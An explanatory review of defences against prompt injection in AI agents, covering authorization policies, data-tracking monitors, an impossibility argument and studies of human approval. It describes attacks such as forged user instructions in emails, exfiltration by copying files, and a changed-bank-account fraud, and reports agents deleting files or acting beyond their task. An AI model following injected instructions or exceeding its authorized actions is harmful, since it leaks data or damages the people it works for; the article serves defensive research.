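An agent that has read confidential data can no longer send anything outside the company. An attacker might try to get around this rule by having the agent copy the data into another file and send that file to a colleague. The policy can therefore also forbid specific longer sequences of calls.

The system also binds the session to a declared task, which lists the resources and types of action the work needs. The person or system that starts the session declares the task beforehand, so it is stronger evidence than AgentCap's declared purpose, which comes from the model.

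Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the system admits actions one at a time and, for each forbidden outcome, *X* contains at least one pair that the outcome requires. The second condition is demanding. In a test on InjecAgent's 544 data-theft cases, the full set of pairs stopped every attack, but 39.9% succeeded when a single pair was missing.

Most tests of prompt injection mix two questions, whether the model falls for the attack and whether the system then stops the call. Muruaga separated them by assuming the attack on the model had worked. In 609 combinations of an AgentDojo task and an attack, the test software inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call.

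| Attacker's goal | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the kind of theft | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without the checks because they depended on something the agent hadn't yet done. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded despite the checks, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, an agent whose task allowed it to write could also create the calendar event the attacker wanted. The other four deleted a file after reading, a combination of actions that the policy had left out.

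Because the software inserted the call, the model's resistance to injection had little influence on these results. The test also covered only attacks that made one fixed call at a fixed moment. A real attacker could spread an attack over many turns or change it after a refusal.

In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 949 attacked instances, the protection also reduced the share of user tasks completed. The share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

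Forbidding a pair of actions works only if the task doesn't need both. If Ana asks an agent to read the invoices and send the auditor the totals, the rule would block the task. Muruaga lets a declared task lift the ban, but the agent could then send the raw rows as well. The record also covers only one session, so the rule doesn't stop an agent that reads the data in one session and sends it in another.

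Hossain and colleagues track the data instead of the types of action. Their monitor records what went into each file, and every new file inherits the history of its inputs. Because the permitted totals come from the same raw rows, the monitor must also record whether the agent copied the rows or added them up. In tests with two small open-weight models, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't assess reduced harmful effects from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, in 120 attacked runs each. It also caused each model to complete four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When part of the record was missing, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless runs, because the monitor blocked what it couldn't trace.

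### What authorization can settle

Muruaga argues that the damage from prompt injection is largely an authorization problem. An agent that can't send data outside the company can't leak it, whatever text it reads. The inserted-call test supports this for data theft, because the checks prevented it even though the attacker in effect controlled the model.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further support, this time against an attacker that adapts. The system derives permissions from the user's authenticated request and checks the effects of each call against them. An automated search for working attacks succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without the defence and on none with it, though with so few targets, the true success rate with the defence could still be as high as 11.4%. Switching parts of the system on and off showed that most of the protection came from checking effects against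 permissions. In that comparison, tracking suspicious data alone also stopped the AgentDojo attacks, but it reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the check on effects reduced it to 64.6%.

However, all 30 targets lay outside the user's authority, so the search did not test harmful calls within it. Muruaga's own results show that many such calls can get through. When the test attempted all 510 of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks, which need only one harmful action, 60.4% still got through. He places such attacks outside his system's scope and says they need checks on arguments.

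The opposing view is that authorization can't settle what the user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack that works by misrepresenting the situation without also blocking some legitimate actions. Suppose supplier B emails that its bank account has changed. If the message is true, the agent should pay the new account, and if a thief wrote it, the agent should not. If nothing the agent can verify distinguishes the two cases, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both:

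```
chance of paying the thief            = p
chance of refusing the real supplier  = 1 − p
```

The two error rates always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. More evidence can remove this trade-off, but a more robust model can't, because the trade-off applies to a model's judgement as much as to a written policy. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how often such indistinguishable cases occur, since that depends on what the agent can verify.

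Their experiments partly support the case for outside checks. One model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had asked it only to read and summarize them. The emails tried to make the assistant send a message, often by quoting a forged instruction from the user. Fewer than 1% of the original emails worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but after repeated revision the attack worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. The assistant had no enforcement point. An enforcement point that took permissions only from the user's authenticated request would have blocked every message, however convincing the forged quotation was.

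AgentCap's results indicate that model robustness still matters. With AgentCap in place, 5.09% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o and none against GPT-5.4. The most likely explanation is that the newer model didn't propose the harmful calls that the policies would have missed. Models have continued to improve. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5, from mid-2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. A robust model and an enforcement point fail for different reasons, so each can stop some of what the other misses. Neither helps if the model mistakenly picks an outdated account number from a source the policy trusts.

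Human approval can supply evidence that the software lacks, but people approve many unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced this to 32.5%, and a display that also explained the combined effect reduced it to 24.2%. The last improvement could be due to chance. Real reviewers see far fewer unsafe requests and may be less alert.

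*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day. When participants had to approve each action, they allowed 40% of those that went beyond the assigned task. The figure is 32% without one such action, calling the airport to confirm a flight, which seemed useful to almost everyone. Letting participants set standing rules in advance made matters worse, with 60% of the actions beyond the task going ahead. Participants mostly chose "ask me" and then approved what the agent asked for.

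Outside the laboratory, many people turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval. NIST warns about fatigue, but pressure to deliver may also explain repeated approvals, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

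A company should therefore save its employees' attention for calls that the enforcement point doesn't have enough evidence to decide, and give them a way to find that evidence. For the changed bank account, an approval button next to supplier B's email adds little, because the employee sees the same unverified claim as the agent. An employee could instead confirm the change by phoning supplier B on a number the company already has, and then update the supplier record. The enforcement point could then allow the payment because the new account number would have a trusted source. The agent must not be able to edit that record, or an injected instruction could make it add the thief's account and then pay it.
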